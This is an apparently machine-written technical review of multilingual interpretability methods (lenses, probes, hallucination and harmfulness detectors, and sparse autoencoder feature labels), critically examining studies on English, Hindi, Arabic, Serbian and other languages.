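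They also used a method that doesn't involve output tokens. For each layer, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to each language's hidden states, then identifies which language a new hidden state resembles most. This method also found less English than the logit lens, most clearly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through models such as Llama-3.1.

This agreement doesn't establish that the tuned lens is right, because the two methods can agree for different reasons. The distributions come from hidden states labelled with the language of the input, so this method will tend to detect the input language if a strong trace of it remains. A hidden state could carry that trace and still represent a concept in a form close to English. Holmström and colleagues found that an earlier measure based on such distributions gave misleading results for BLOOM and XGLM. Bayazit and colleagues did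 not use interventions, and they say their comparison can't show which method is right because nobody knows the true latent language.

Belrose and colleagues' interventions don't settle the question either. Every direction they found that strongly affected the lens also affected the model, but the model was also sensitive to directions that hardly affected the lens. An English component could be one of those.

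If a tuned lens trained on Hindi still gives English words at layer 20, that is therefore strong evidence of an English stage, because the training pushed the lens away from English. If it gives only Hindi words, the English stage may be absent or the training may have hidden it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a lens trained on English, which can produce false English readings, as in the two-number example.

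### The Jacobian lens

The same problem arises for other intermediate results. A model working out 3² − 2 has to reach nine before seven, and a researcher may want to see the nine. Anthropic addressed this in July 2026 with a new readout called the Jacobian lens, described in the paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and a shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models*. According to the paper, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on such prompts and is less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

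The Jacobian lens also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding matrix, but it doesn't train the matrix to match the output. It measures how a small change to the hidden state at one layer would change the final hidden state, at the same position and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

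Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same or a later position.

This could make the lens less dependent on the language of its prompts. In the two-number example, the later layers swap the coordinates, so the Jacobian is the swap matrix for every prompt. English prompts alone would give the correct matrix for Hindi, because the method tests changes in every direction, including those in which English states never vary. In real models, though, the effect of a change can depend on the state it starts from, so a direction that matters in Hindi may do little when the prompt is English.

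The thousand prompts come from text that resembles the model's training data, which may be mostly English. The paper's introductory demonstrations, in which Claude models think about citrus fruit or do arithmetic while copying a sentence, are in English, so they don't show how well the lens works on Hindi or Tamil. In its basic form, the method has one direction for each vocabulary token, so it can't directly represent a word that takes several tokens (the paper describes extensions for this). This is a minor limitation in English, but it would exclude most Tamil words in a model that splits them into small pieces.

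### Comparing English, Hindi and pooled translators

The studies above don't show whether someone who wants to read Hindi hidden states should use an English lens, a Hindi lens or a pooled one. Finding out would require training all three on the same model with equal amounts of text, then testing each on new Hindi and English sentences.

Let $D_b(a)$ be the average KL divergence on language $b$ of a lens trained on language $a$. The cost of using the wrong language is then

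$$T(a \to b) = D_b(a) - D_b(b)$$

Belrose and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to measure how well a translator for one layer works on another. Applied to languages, it could distinguish several explanations for a poor reading:

| Result on Hindi text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The English lens does as well as the Hindi lens | Fitting on Hindi is unnecessary, and poor readings have another cause |
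| The English lens does worse, but the pooled lens does as well as the Hindi lens | Hindi uses directions that English text leaves untrained |
| The pooled lens also does worse than the Hindi lens | The languages need conflicting corrections, or the pooled lens needs more training |

The reverse test, $T(\text{Hindi} \to \text{English})$, also matters, because if a Hindi lens does as badly on English as an English lens does on Hindi, the languages differ but English has no special status. Training two English lenses on different samples would show how large a difference can arise by chance. The text in the two languages should cover the same topics, preferably as translations of the same documents, because a lens trained on English web pages might do badly on Hindi news for reasons unrelated to language.

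"Equal amounts of text" can mean equal tokens or equal content. With TinyLlama's tokeniser, 65.5 million tokens hold about 49 million English words but only 3.6 million Odia words. An Odia lens trained on as many tokens as the English one therefore gets far less content, and giving it equal content takes many more tokens. Sarvam-1 would be a good choice for Hindi because the two measures differ little with its tokeniser.

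The test should score the first token of each word separately from the rest, so that easily predicted fragments don't inflate the result. A lower $D$ would show only that a lens predicts the final output better. To find out whether it also describes the middle layers better, researchers would have to alter the directions it relies on and check whether the model's Hindi output changes as the lens predicts.

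Each matrix in a set of translators has $d^2$ numbers and each bias has $d$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. The total for $L$ layers is $L(d^2+d)$. For the three sizes of Llama-2, this gives:

| Model | Layers | Size of hidden state | Parameters per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 537 million |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 5,120 | 1.05 billion |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 5.37 billion |

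The three sets for the smallest model would have 1.6 billion parameters. A separate set for each of Sangraha's eleven languages, plus a pooled one, would have 6.4 billion, almost as many as the model itself. Sharing the matrices and giving each language its own biases would add only 131,072 parameters per language. If a Hindi lens built this way did as well as a full one, it would mean that most of the difference between the languages is a constant shift in the hidden states.

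Training a set of lenses should take under an hour if Belrose and colleagues' figure holds for the model in question. Bayazit and colleagues have already trained balanced lenses on 27 languages for several models, so anyone who trains English-only and Hindi-only lenses with the same settings could make the comparison.

### Confidence calibration

A language-specific calibration layer adjusts how a tool reads hidden states. This is easy to confuse with confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 should be correct.

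Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied this in eight families of models and more than 100 languages, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total, and the last term is the gap between the group's accuracy and its average confidence. For Llama-3, the error was 4.6% in English, 28.3% in Hindi and 24.9% in Bengali. Aya's error was high in every language, including 20.7% in English and 30.2% in Hindi.

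A model can have a low error in a language and still perform poorly in it. Llama-3 had an error of only 8.2% in Yoruba, but it answered just 27.4% of the questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to earlier layers and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the final answer. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. The best layers began at about layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya. Choosing different layers for each language improved calibration without training the model.

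They suggest that the last layers adapt hidden states to English-style output and lose a confidence signal that the languages share. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Aya is overconfident, so an earlier layer could be better calibrated just because it is less confident. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3 is underconfident in languages other than English and shows the same pattern.

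These results are another reason to be careful with trained lenses. A tuned lens learns to copy the final layer's probabilities, including any miscalibration. If layer 26 holds a better estimate of how likely a Hindi answer is to be right, a perfectly trained tuned lens at that layer would replace it with the final layer's worse estimate. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a model's answer in Hindi would do better to check the late layers' untrained readouts against questions with known answers.

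## Classifiers trained on hidden states: grammar, truthfulness and safety

A lens describes a hidden state by listing tokens, so it is of little use when the tokens are stray bytes. A probe avoids this problem because its output is a label that the researcher has chosen, such as "feminine" or "false". The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes a probability from the hidden state $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

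Here $w$ is a direction, $b$ is an offset, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for examples with the label and low for the rest.

Researchers use probes to compare languages in two ways. Some train and test a separate probe in each language and look at how its accuracy changes from layer to layer. This can show, for example, whether a subject's grammatical number becomes easy to extract at the same depth in Hindi as in English. Others test zero-shot transfer by applying a probe trained on English to Hindi without retraining it.

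### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe can score well without finding any grammar in the hidden states. For example, a probe trained to label words as nouns, verbs and so on can memorise that *walk* is a verb if the hidden state reveals which word it belongs to.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, the researcher gives every word a random label and keeps it fixed, so that *walk* might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. A new probe of the same kind then learns these labels. Knowledge of grammar can't help it, so it has to memorise. The gap between the two results is called selectivity:

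$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control may be mostly memorising. If it scored 60% on the control, more of its accuracy would be due to information in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at labelling parts of speech, with similar accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds the same kind of control for a part-of-speech dataset in African languages.

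Selectivity is hard to compare between languages, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy on a control task is to memorise every word and guess the most common label for new ones. This works less well when fewer of the test words occur in the training set. Nouns and verbs have many forms in a morphologically rich language, so more of the test words will be new. If 95% of the English test words but only 70% of the Tamil ones had appeared in training, a probe that had memorised every training word would still do much worse on the Tamil control. The Tamil probe would then look more selective, whatever the hidden states contained.

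The tokeniser may also affect control-task accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the hidden states come from a randomised model, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. A word that takes one token is presumably easier to recognise from a single hidden state than one that takes twelve.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so it scores worse.

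Passing these checks doesn't show that the model uses the property a probe detects, as *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, also points out. For example, the hidden states could record that a Hindi noun is feminine while the model picks the verb ending based on something else, such as a word pattern common in its training data.

### Layer profiles in six Indian languages

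*INDICSENTEVAL* (Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues, 2024) trained same-language probes on nine models in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. Its benchmark has about 47,000 sentences labelled for eight properties. The models are now old. Two of them, MuRIL and IndicBERT, specialise in Indian languages, and the other seven are general multilingual models. Three of the seven (BLOOM, XGLM and mGPT) are decoders, which read from left to right and generate text as chatbots do. For the other four (mBERT, XLM-R, InfoXLM and mT5), the hidden states came from an encoder, which reads the whole sentence at once.

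For each sentence, Aravapalli and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens and trained logistic regression to predict the property. They also ran five of the eight tasks in English. The table shows the layers where accuracy was highest:

| Property | English, all models | Indian languages, encoders and Indian-language models | Indian languages, decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | early | early | late |
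| Depth of the sentence's syntax tree | middle | middle in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam | no clear pattern |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | late | late | late in Hindi and Urdu, early in Kannada, Malayalam and Telugu |
| Number of the subject | late | middle in Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Telugu | late in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu |
| Number of the object | late | late in Hindi and Marathi | late in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu |

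The profile for English was nearly the same in all nine models, while the profiles for the Indian languages varied by model and language. Aravapalli and colleagues suggest that the general models saw too little text in these languages to learn them deeply.

Differences between the datasets could account for some of this. The English sentences came from an older benchmark, SentEval. The tree-depth task also measured something different in the Indian languages, because the only trees available for them link each word to the word it depends on instead of grouping words into phrases. To confidently attribute the results to the models, researchers would need translations of the same sentences with the same kind of labels.

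No model was best on every task. IndicBERT was the most accurate on sentence length, InfoXLM and mT5 on tree depth, and MuRIL on swapped words. MuRIL was also the most accurate overall on the number, gender and person tasks, though it was the worst at identifying the object's number in Kannada. Aravapalli and colleagues conclude that the two Indian-language models, IndicBERT and MuRIL, capture these languages best. But when they averaged over each type of model, the general decoders scored highest on the verb tasks in most languages.

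The verb tasks (gender, number and person) have no counterpart in the English set. In Hindi, "the boy went" is लड़का गया (*laṛkā gayā*) and "the girl went" is लड़की गई (*laṛkī gaī*), so the verb shows the gender of the subject. Accuracy on these tasks was usually highest in the last layer, but in Marathi and Urdu it was highest in the first few layers. Aravapalli and colleagues infer from this that the tasks are straightforward in those two languages.

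In the early layers, a probe may succeed just by detecting a few letters, because the ending of *gaī* marks its gender. That would show that the hidden state contains the verb's spelling, but not that the model has matched the verb to its subject. A better test would be whether a probe can predict the verb's gender before the model has read the verb.

#### What happened when words were missing

Aravapalli and colleagues also altered the test sentences in 13 ways and measured what share of its original accuracy each probe kept:

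$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered sentences}}{\text{accuracy on original sentences}}$$

They call this robustness. Some of the averages over all models, layers and languages were:

| Change to the sentence | Tree depth | Number of the subject | Gender of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all nouns | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Remove all verbs | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Remove all nouns and verbs | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
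| Shuffle the words | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The verb-gender probes seem to rely on the verb, since they lost much more accuracy without the verbs than without the nouns. Removing the last word of the sentence also lowered their accuracy more than removing the first (0.81 against 0.91), as expected in languages where the verb usually comes last.

The subject-number results are harder to interpret. The probes kept 92% of their accuracy with every noun and verb removed, even though a sentence normally has no subject left at that point. The remaining words can still indicate number, because adjectives often agree with nouns. But a simpler explanation is that most subjects are singular, so a probe that always predicts "singular" does well whichever words are removed. The swapped-word task has a similar problem, because only about a fifth of the sentences contain a swap. A probe that never predicts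 one is right about 80% of the time.

This also affects the ranking of the models. Aravapalli and colleagues found that InfoXLM, BLOOM, mT5 and mGPT were more robust than mBERT and the two Indian-language models. But a probe that has learned nothing from the hidden states will perform about as badly after the sentence changes as before. High robustness can therefore be a sign of a bad probe. XLM-R, for example, was weak on the number, gender and person tasks, yet its robustness was 1.03 for subject number and 1.00 for verb number. Comparing each probe with a majority guess, before and after the change, would distinguish robust probes from those that learned nothing.

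### Case and gender beyond India

A probe's performance in a language also depends on how openly the language marks the property. *Understanding or Memorizing?* summarises earlier multilingual work as finding that case, gender and number are often accessible in hidden states, but that results vary a good deal between languages. German case is difficult because nouns mostly don't change form to show it, which leaves the articles to mark both case and gender with only a handful of forms. *Der* is the masculine article for a subject, but in *der Frau* it is feminine and the phrase means "to the woman" or "of the woman".

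In Russian, by contrast, the past tense marks gender on the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses the pair *ходил* (*khodil*) and *ходила* (*khodila*), which mean "walked" with a masculine and a feminine subject, respectively. A probe could tell them apart by the last letter.

Case in German is harder to probe for than gender in Russian, because the hidden state has to contain information from the rest of the sentence. A lower score on the German probe therefore doesn't mean that the model is worse at German. A good baseline would be a classifier that uses only the word's spelling, because any advantage the probe has over it must come from the model's processing.

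More recent work studies models that generate text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) looks for word identity and inflection in modern language models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) argues that models represent grammatical concepts in a shared way across very different languages. If so, a probe for singular and plural trained on English should work nearly as well on Turkish or Tamil. Some properties can't transfer this way. English verbs don't mark gender, for example, so a probe for verb gender in Hindi can't be trained on English.

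### Two reasons why an English probe fails

Truthfulness does exist in every language, which makes it a better test of transfer. Suppose a probe learns to tell true answers from false ones in English, and then performs at chance in Hindi. Let $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ be the average hidden states for true and false answers in Hindi. The average gap between the scores that the English probe gives them is

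$$w_{\text{English}}\cdot(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}})$$

This is zero if the two averages are equal, in which case the Hindi hidden states may not distinguish true from false at all. It is also zero if the averages differ only in directions perpendicular to $w_{\text{English}}$, and then the English probe misses information that is present.

Retraining the probe on labelled Hindi examples distinguishes these possibilities, as retraining on Tamil did in the tense example. If the Hindi probe fails too, the property may be absent, but the probe may have had too few examples, or the model may encode the property in another layer or at another token. The Hindi probe should have as many training examples as the English one, and a control task to rule out memorisation.

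A probe trained on English sometimes has the right direction for another language but the wrong threshold. If Hindi hidden states are all shifted one way, the English probe may classify every answer as false while still giving the false ones higher scores. Most studies of truthfulness probes use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which such a shift does not affect. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe tends to rank true answers above false ones.

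### Hallucination detectors in five languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared probes trained on English, on the target language and on both. A hallucination detector is a classifier meant to spot hallucinations, which are fluent but wrong answers. They tested two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

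Three of Datta and colleagues' tasks ask for a capital, a country or an official language, with about 2,400 to 2,500 questions each, translated from English by GPT-4o-mini. The other two are sets of about 2,500 multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities, and neither includes Urdu. The detector is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Its input is the model's last-layer hidden state at the first token of the answer. Datta and colleagues trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

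On the questions about capitals, the average AUROC over the four models (multiplied by 100) was:

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Hindi | 70 | 54 | 68 |
| Bengali | 71 | 56 | 71 |
| Urdu | 70 | 52 | 67 |

The detector had an AUROC of 80 in English. The English-trained detector was nearly useless in Hindi and Urdu, but retraining raised the score there to 70. The hidden states in those languages therefore contained a usable signal, most of which the English-trained detector did not pick up. Changing its threshold would not have helped, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. These figures are for the version of the detector that uses the output of the model's attention step, and another version showed the same pattern.

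Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a one-dimensional example. Suppose English hallucinations cluster around −5 and correct answers around 5, while Urdu hallucinations cluster around 10 and correct answers around −10. Each language is easy to split with its own threshold, but the English rule gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong. The example is more extreme than their results, since a complete reversal would give an AUROC near 0. The average AUROC of 52 for Urdu suggests that the direction learned from English has little to do with truth in Urdu.

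The same example shows why pooled training can work without a shared direction. Along the line, the clusters run correct (Urdu), hallucinated (English), correct (English), hallucinated (Urdu). A single threshold can classify at most three of the four correctly, but a network with a hidden layer can learn several thresholds and classify all four. The detector may therefore have learned a separate rule for each of the five languages, so the success of pooled training doesn't show that the model has one truth direction for all of them.

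The pooled training set also included examples in the test language and, for the capitals task, had about five times as much data as the other training sets. Datta and colleagues didn't train a detector on four languages and test it on the fifth, so their results don't show how well a pooled detector would work on a language outside the pool, such as Odia.

#### A smaller loss on multiple-choice questions

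The gap between English-trained and same-language detectors varied widely by task. It was 12 to 18 points for capitals and roughly 18 to 34 points for countries and official languages (calculated from the percentages Datta and colleagues report). It was about 2 to 7 points on the multiple-choice questions.

The form of the answer may explain this. The detector reads the last layer, where the model is about to write a token, and a Hindi answer to a question about a capital begins with a different token from the English one. In the multiple-choice tasks, the prompts ask for a letter from A to D in every language, so the hidden states have more in common. If this is right, a detector that reads a middle layer might transfer better. Another reason for the smaller loss is that some same-language detectors were weak. In Bengali they scored 64 on science and 62 on the humanities, so an English-trained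 detector couldn't score much lower.

#### How stable the detectors are

Datta and colleagues' main claim is that detectors lose less performance in low-resource languages than the models themselves do. From English to Hindi, the models' average accuracy on capitals fell from 77% to 32%, while the AUROC of a same-language detector fell from 80 to 70. But the two scales aren't comparable. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, so the detector's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 30 points to 20.

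For multiple-choice questions, guessing also gives the model 25% accuracy. On the humanities questions, the model's accuracy was 66% in English and 42% in Bengali, so it lost 59% of its advantage over guessing. The detector's AUROC fell from 76 in English to 62 in Bengali. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 50, the detector lost 54% of its advantage, about the same proportion as the model.

The labels are noisier outside English as well. An answer counted as correct if it contained the exact reference answer, so spelling variants caused errors. One Hindi answer spelled Vandalia as वांडलिया, but the reference had वंडालिया, so it counted as a hallucination. When people checked samples of the answers about capitals, they agreed with the label 90% of the time in English and 80% in Hindi. Some classes were also very small. Mistral-7B got only 5% of the country questions right in Bengali and Urdu,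 or about 25 correct answers in a test set of 500.

### Transfer between English and Arabic

The results for Arabic are less uniform. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors in both languages and tested them in both directions on six models. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with translations into Arabic that they checked by hand. GPT-4o judged whether the models' answers were right. The AUROC values, multiplied by 100, were:

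| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 67 | 78 | 78 | 66 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 76 | 73 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 71 | 67 | 60 |
| Ministral-8B | 72 | 79 | 63 | 66 |
| ALLaM-7B | 70 | 65 | 51 | 57 |
| SILMA-9B | 70 | 79 | 43 | 44 |

Whether an English detector works in Arabic depends heavily on the model. Phi-4-mini's English detector did as well in Arabic as its Arabic detector, and the English detectors for Aya and Qwen2.5 lost only a few points. SILMA's detector fell below 50 in both directions, although its same-language detector was among the best in Arabic, so the signal was present but took a different form in each language. The detectors that transferred worst into Arabic were those for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models whose developers focused on Arabic. Alansari and colleagues think the mix of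 training text is the reason, but two models are too few to establish that.

Transfer can also work only one way. Aya's English-trained detector was nearly as good as its Arabic-trained one on Arabic answers, but the Arabic-trained detector lost 26 points on English answers. A shared truth direction should transfer about equally well both ways, so something else must differ between the languages, such as the strength of the signal.

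These detectors used statistics as inputs rather than the hidden states themselves, which may have helped them. The statistics included how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next and how confident the model is in each token. They don't depend on which direction the model uses for truth. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the statistics separately for each language, because token probabilities were lower and more spread out in Arabic, which they attribute to its complex word forms. The rescaling needs Arabic answers but no Arabic labels, so it would take little work to do for other languages.

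Unlike the other studies, this one also tested transfer between two sets of Arabic questions. Alansari and colleagues trained a detector on one set, HalluScore, and tested it on the other, the Arabic version of TruthfulQA. For ALLaM, changing the questions reduced AUROC from 65 to 44, a larger drop than changing the language from English to Arabic caused. For SILMA, changing the questions reduced AUROC by about 5 points, while changing the language reduced it by 36. Language may therefore have little to do with the failed transfer from English to Arabic in ALLaM, but the failure in SILMA is hard to explain any other way.

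With only 193 questions in the test set, differences of a few points may be noise.

### When a high score may not be about truth

Other studies report much higher scores than these for languages other than English. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English benchmarks into French, Bangla (Bengali) and Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script. On one benchmark, its detector had an AUROC with Mistral-7B of 98.4 in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bangla and 78.5 in Amharic. The detector combines several layers of neural networks with six other classifiers, so it has far more capacity than a linear probe to learn shortcuts.

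Alvi and colleagues describe this as cross-lingual generalisation "without language-specific fine-tuning". It isn't clear whether they trained the detector on English alone or on each language in turn, since the phrase may mean only that they left the language model unchanged. If they trained it only on English, the score of 89.1 in Bangla is strong evidence of transfer. If not, it shows only that the hidden states contain a signal in Bangla. The drop in Amharic is similarly unclear, since it could come from training the detector on English or from the language model being weak in Amharic.

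On the second benchmark, the correct answers are the reference answers, while a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the wrong ones. A detector could therefore also tell them apart by learning to recognise Gemma's style. Having the same model write both the right and the wrong answers would remove this clue.

#### Hindi mixed with English

Many Hindi speakers mix English words into their sentences, a style known as Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained linear probes on either English or Hindi and tested them on Hinglish. This comes close to testing transfer from English to Hindi, because a program made the Hinglish sentences by replacing some nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi sentences with English ones. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each question came with a passage containing the answer.

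AUROC on Hinglish ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. On average, English-trained probes scored 0.03 lower than probes trained on Hinglish, and Hindi-trained probes scored 0.01 higher. Singh concludes that the truthfulness signal persists when languages are mixed.

The Hindi probes may have done better because their training data included a version of every test question. Each Hinglish item is an altered copy of a Hindi item, and Singh trained the Hindi probes on all the Hindi items. The two versions usually had the same label, since the models did about equally badly on both. Keeping the test questions out of the Hindi training set would show how much this overlap matters.

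The labels are a more serious concern. Llama's answers were labelled faithful for 86% of the questions in English and 24% in Hindi. Mistral's share fell from 61% in English to under 1% in Hindi (17 of 2,242), which is very low for questions whose answers are in the passage. An answer counted as faithful if enough of its words matched the reference answer, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question would have counted as a hallucination. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often answer in English when the question is in another language, and wrote prompts to prevent it. Singh's instructions to the models don't say which language to use.

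If many of the "hallucinations" were correct answers in English, the probes may have learned to detect the language of the answer. That would be easy to read from the hidden states and could by itself produce an AUROC near 0.99. Checking a sample of the Hindi answers by hand would show whether many were mislabeled in this way. Without that check, the results are weak evidence about truthfulness. The Mistral results would be uncertain even with it, because so few answers counted as faithful.

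### A harmfulness probe in four African languages

Developers might also use probes to detect harmful requests, but most of their labelled examples are in English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless English prompts and applied it unchanged to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The probe was accurate in English at every layer they tested. In the other languages, its confidence that harmful prompts were harmful was often low and varied by language, model and layer.

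Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fail to connect harmful prompts in these languages to what they learned about harm in English. The probe results are consistent with that, but they would look the same if the models recognised the harm and represented it in another direction. A shifted threshold could also lower the probe's confidence without affecting how well it ranks the prompts. Training a probe on labelled prompts in each language would show which explanation is right. A low score from an English-trained probe is therefore no reason to think that a Hausa prompt is safe.

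## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels across scripts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from unlabelled text, so unlike a probe, it doesn't need labelled examples, which are scarce in most languages. Researchers still need to work out what each feature means, and because one SAE can have more than 100,000 features, they usually have another language model label them. Anyone who looks up a feature labelled "diseases" or "deception" is therefore relying on both the SAE and the labelling model, and English can influence either.

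### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE rebuilds a hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum of feature directions, $\hat h = b+\sum_k a_k f_k$. A part called the encoder computes the weights $a_k$, known as activations:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h-b)+c\big)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix $W$, the offsets $b$ and $c$, and the directions $f_k$ to minimise the following quantity, averaged over hidden states from a large sample of text:

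$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second penalizes activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations, while JumpReLU SAEs set an activation to zero unless it exceeds that feature's own threshold.

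Training minimises an average over tokens, so common languages have more influence on which features the SAE learns. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, in which 40 to 45% of pages are in English and 0.2 to 0.27% in Serbian. Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature, and 45% of its training tokens are English and 0.25% are Serbian. A feature that reduced the error by 10 units on every Serbian token would lower the average error by 0.025 units. One that reduced it by 0.1 units on every English token would lower the average by 0.045. Training would favour the English feature, although the Serbian one reduces the error per token a hundred times as much.

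An SAE trained on English can work for other languages if the model uses the same directions for them as for English. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reports that SAEs trained on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English, also reconstructed hidden states from other languages effectively.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The usual way to label a feature is as follows:

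1. Run a large sample of text through the model and the SAE, and find the passages where the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description.
3. To check the label, give it to another language model with new passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.

Many public labels are produced using only the first two steps. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, carried out all three steps for features that are active mainly in one language. The checking model was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the passages it predicted would activate a feature, 85% did, but it identified only 64% of the passages that activated one. The labels were therefore too narrow more often than too broad.

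The examples used to label a feature can also hide its link to a language. Andrylie and colleagues show two features from Llama-3.2-1B that their method classifies as specific to English, but neither label mentions English. One label describes conversational and narrative fragments, and the other describes structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers, dates and conjunctions. If every strongly activating example is in English, the labeller has no contrasting examples to show that the language is the common factor.

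A rare language may not appear among the examples a labeller sees. If the labeller sees 20 passages from a sample that is 0.25% Serbian, and Serbian passages are as likely to be chosen as any others, there is a 95% chance that none is Serbian. The labeller may also be worse at some languages. It could identify a set of passages as Odia but miss that they are all about floods.

### The same sentence in two Serbian scripts

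Researchers can use Serbian's two scripts to test whether features depend on script, because a fixed letter mapping converts *град* to *grad* ("city") without losing anything.

Karne took 300 sentences on news, travel and educational topics from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Karne paired each version with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the paraphrases in English, 91% in Russian and 71% in Serbian, and corrected the rest.

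Karne ran these texts through Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and through SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection made for the Gemma 3 models. The SAEs had 16,384 features per layer. For each text, Karne recorded the set of features active at the last token, then compared pairs of sets with the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index of two feature sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Suppose the Latin-script version of a sentence activates features 3, 17, 42, 80 and 95, and the Cyrillic version activates 3, 17, 42 and 101. The two versions share three of the six distinct features, so the index is 0.5.

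The table gives the averages over all layers. At layer 31, a text activated about 22 features on average, so the last column shows how many features two texts with 22 each would share at that row's average.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Features shared, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | an English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
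| Language | the same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

Changing the script changed the features less than paraphrasing did. Texts that had only their meaning in common still shared far more features than unrelated texts did, with overlap peaking at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Differences in token count accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts.

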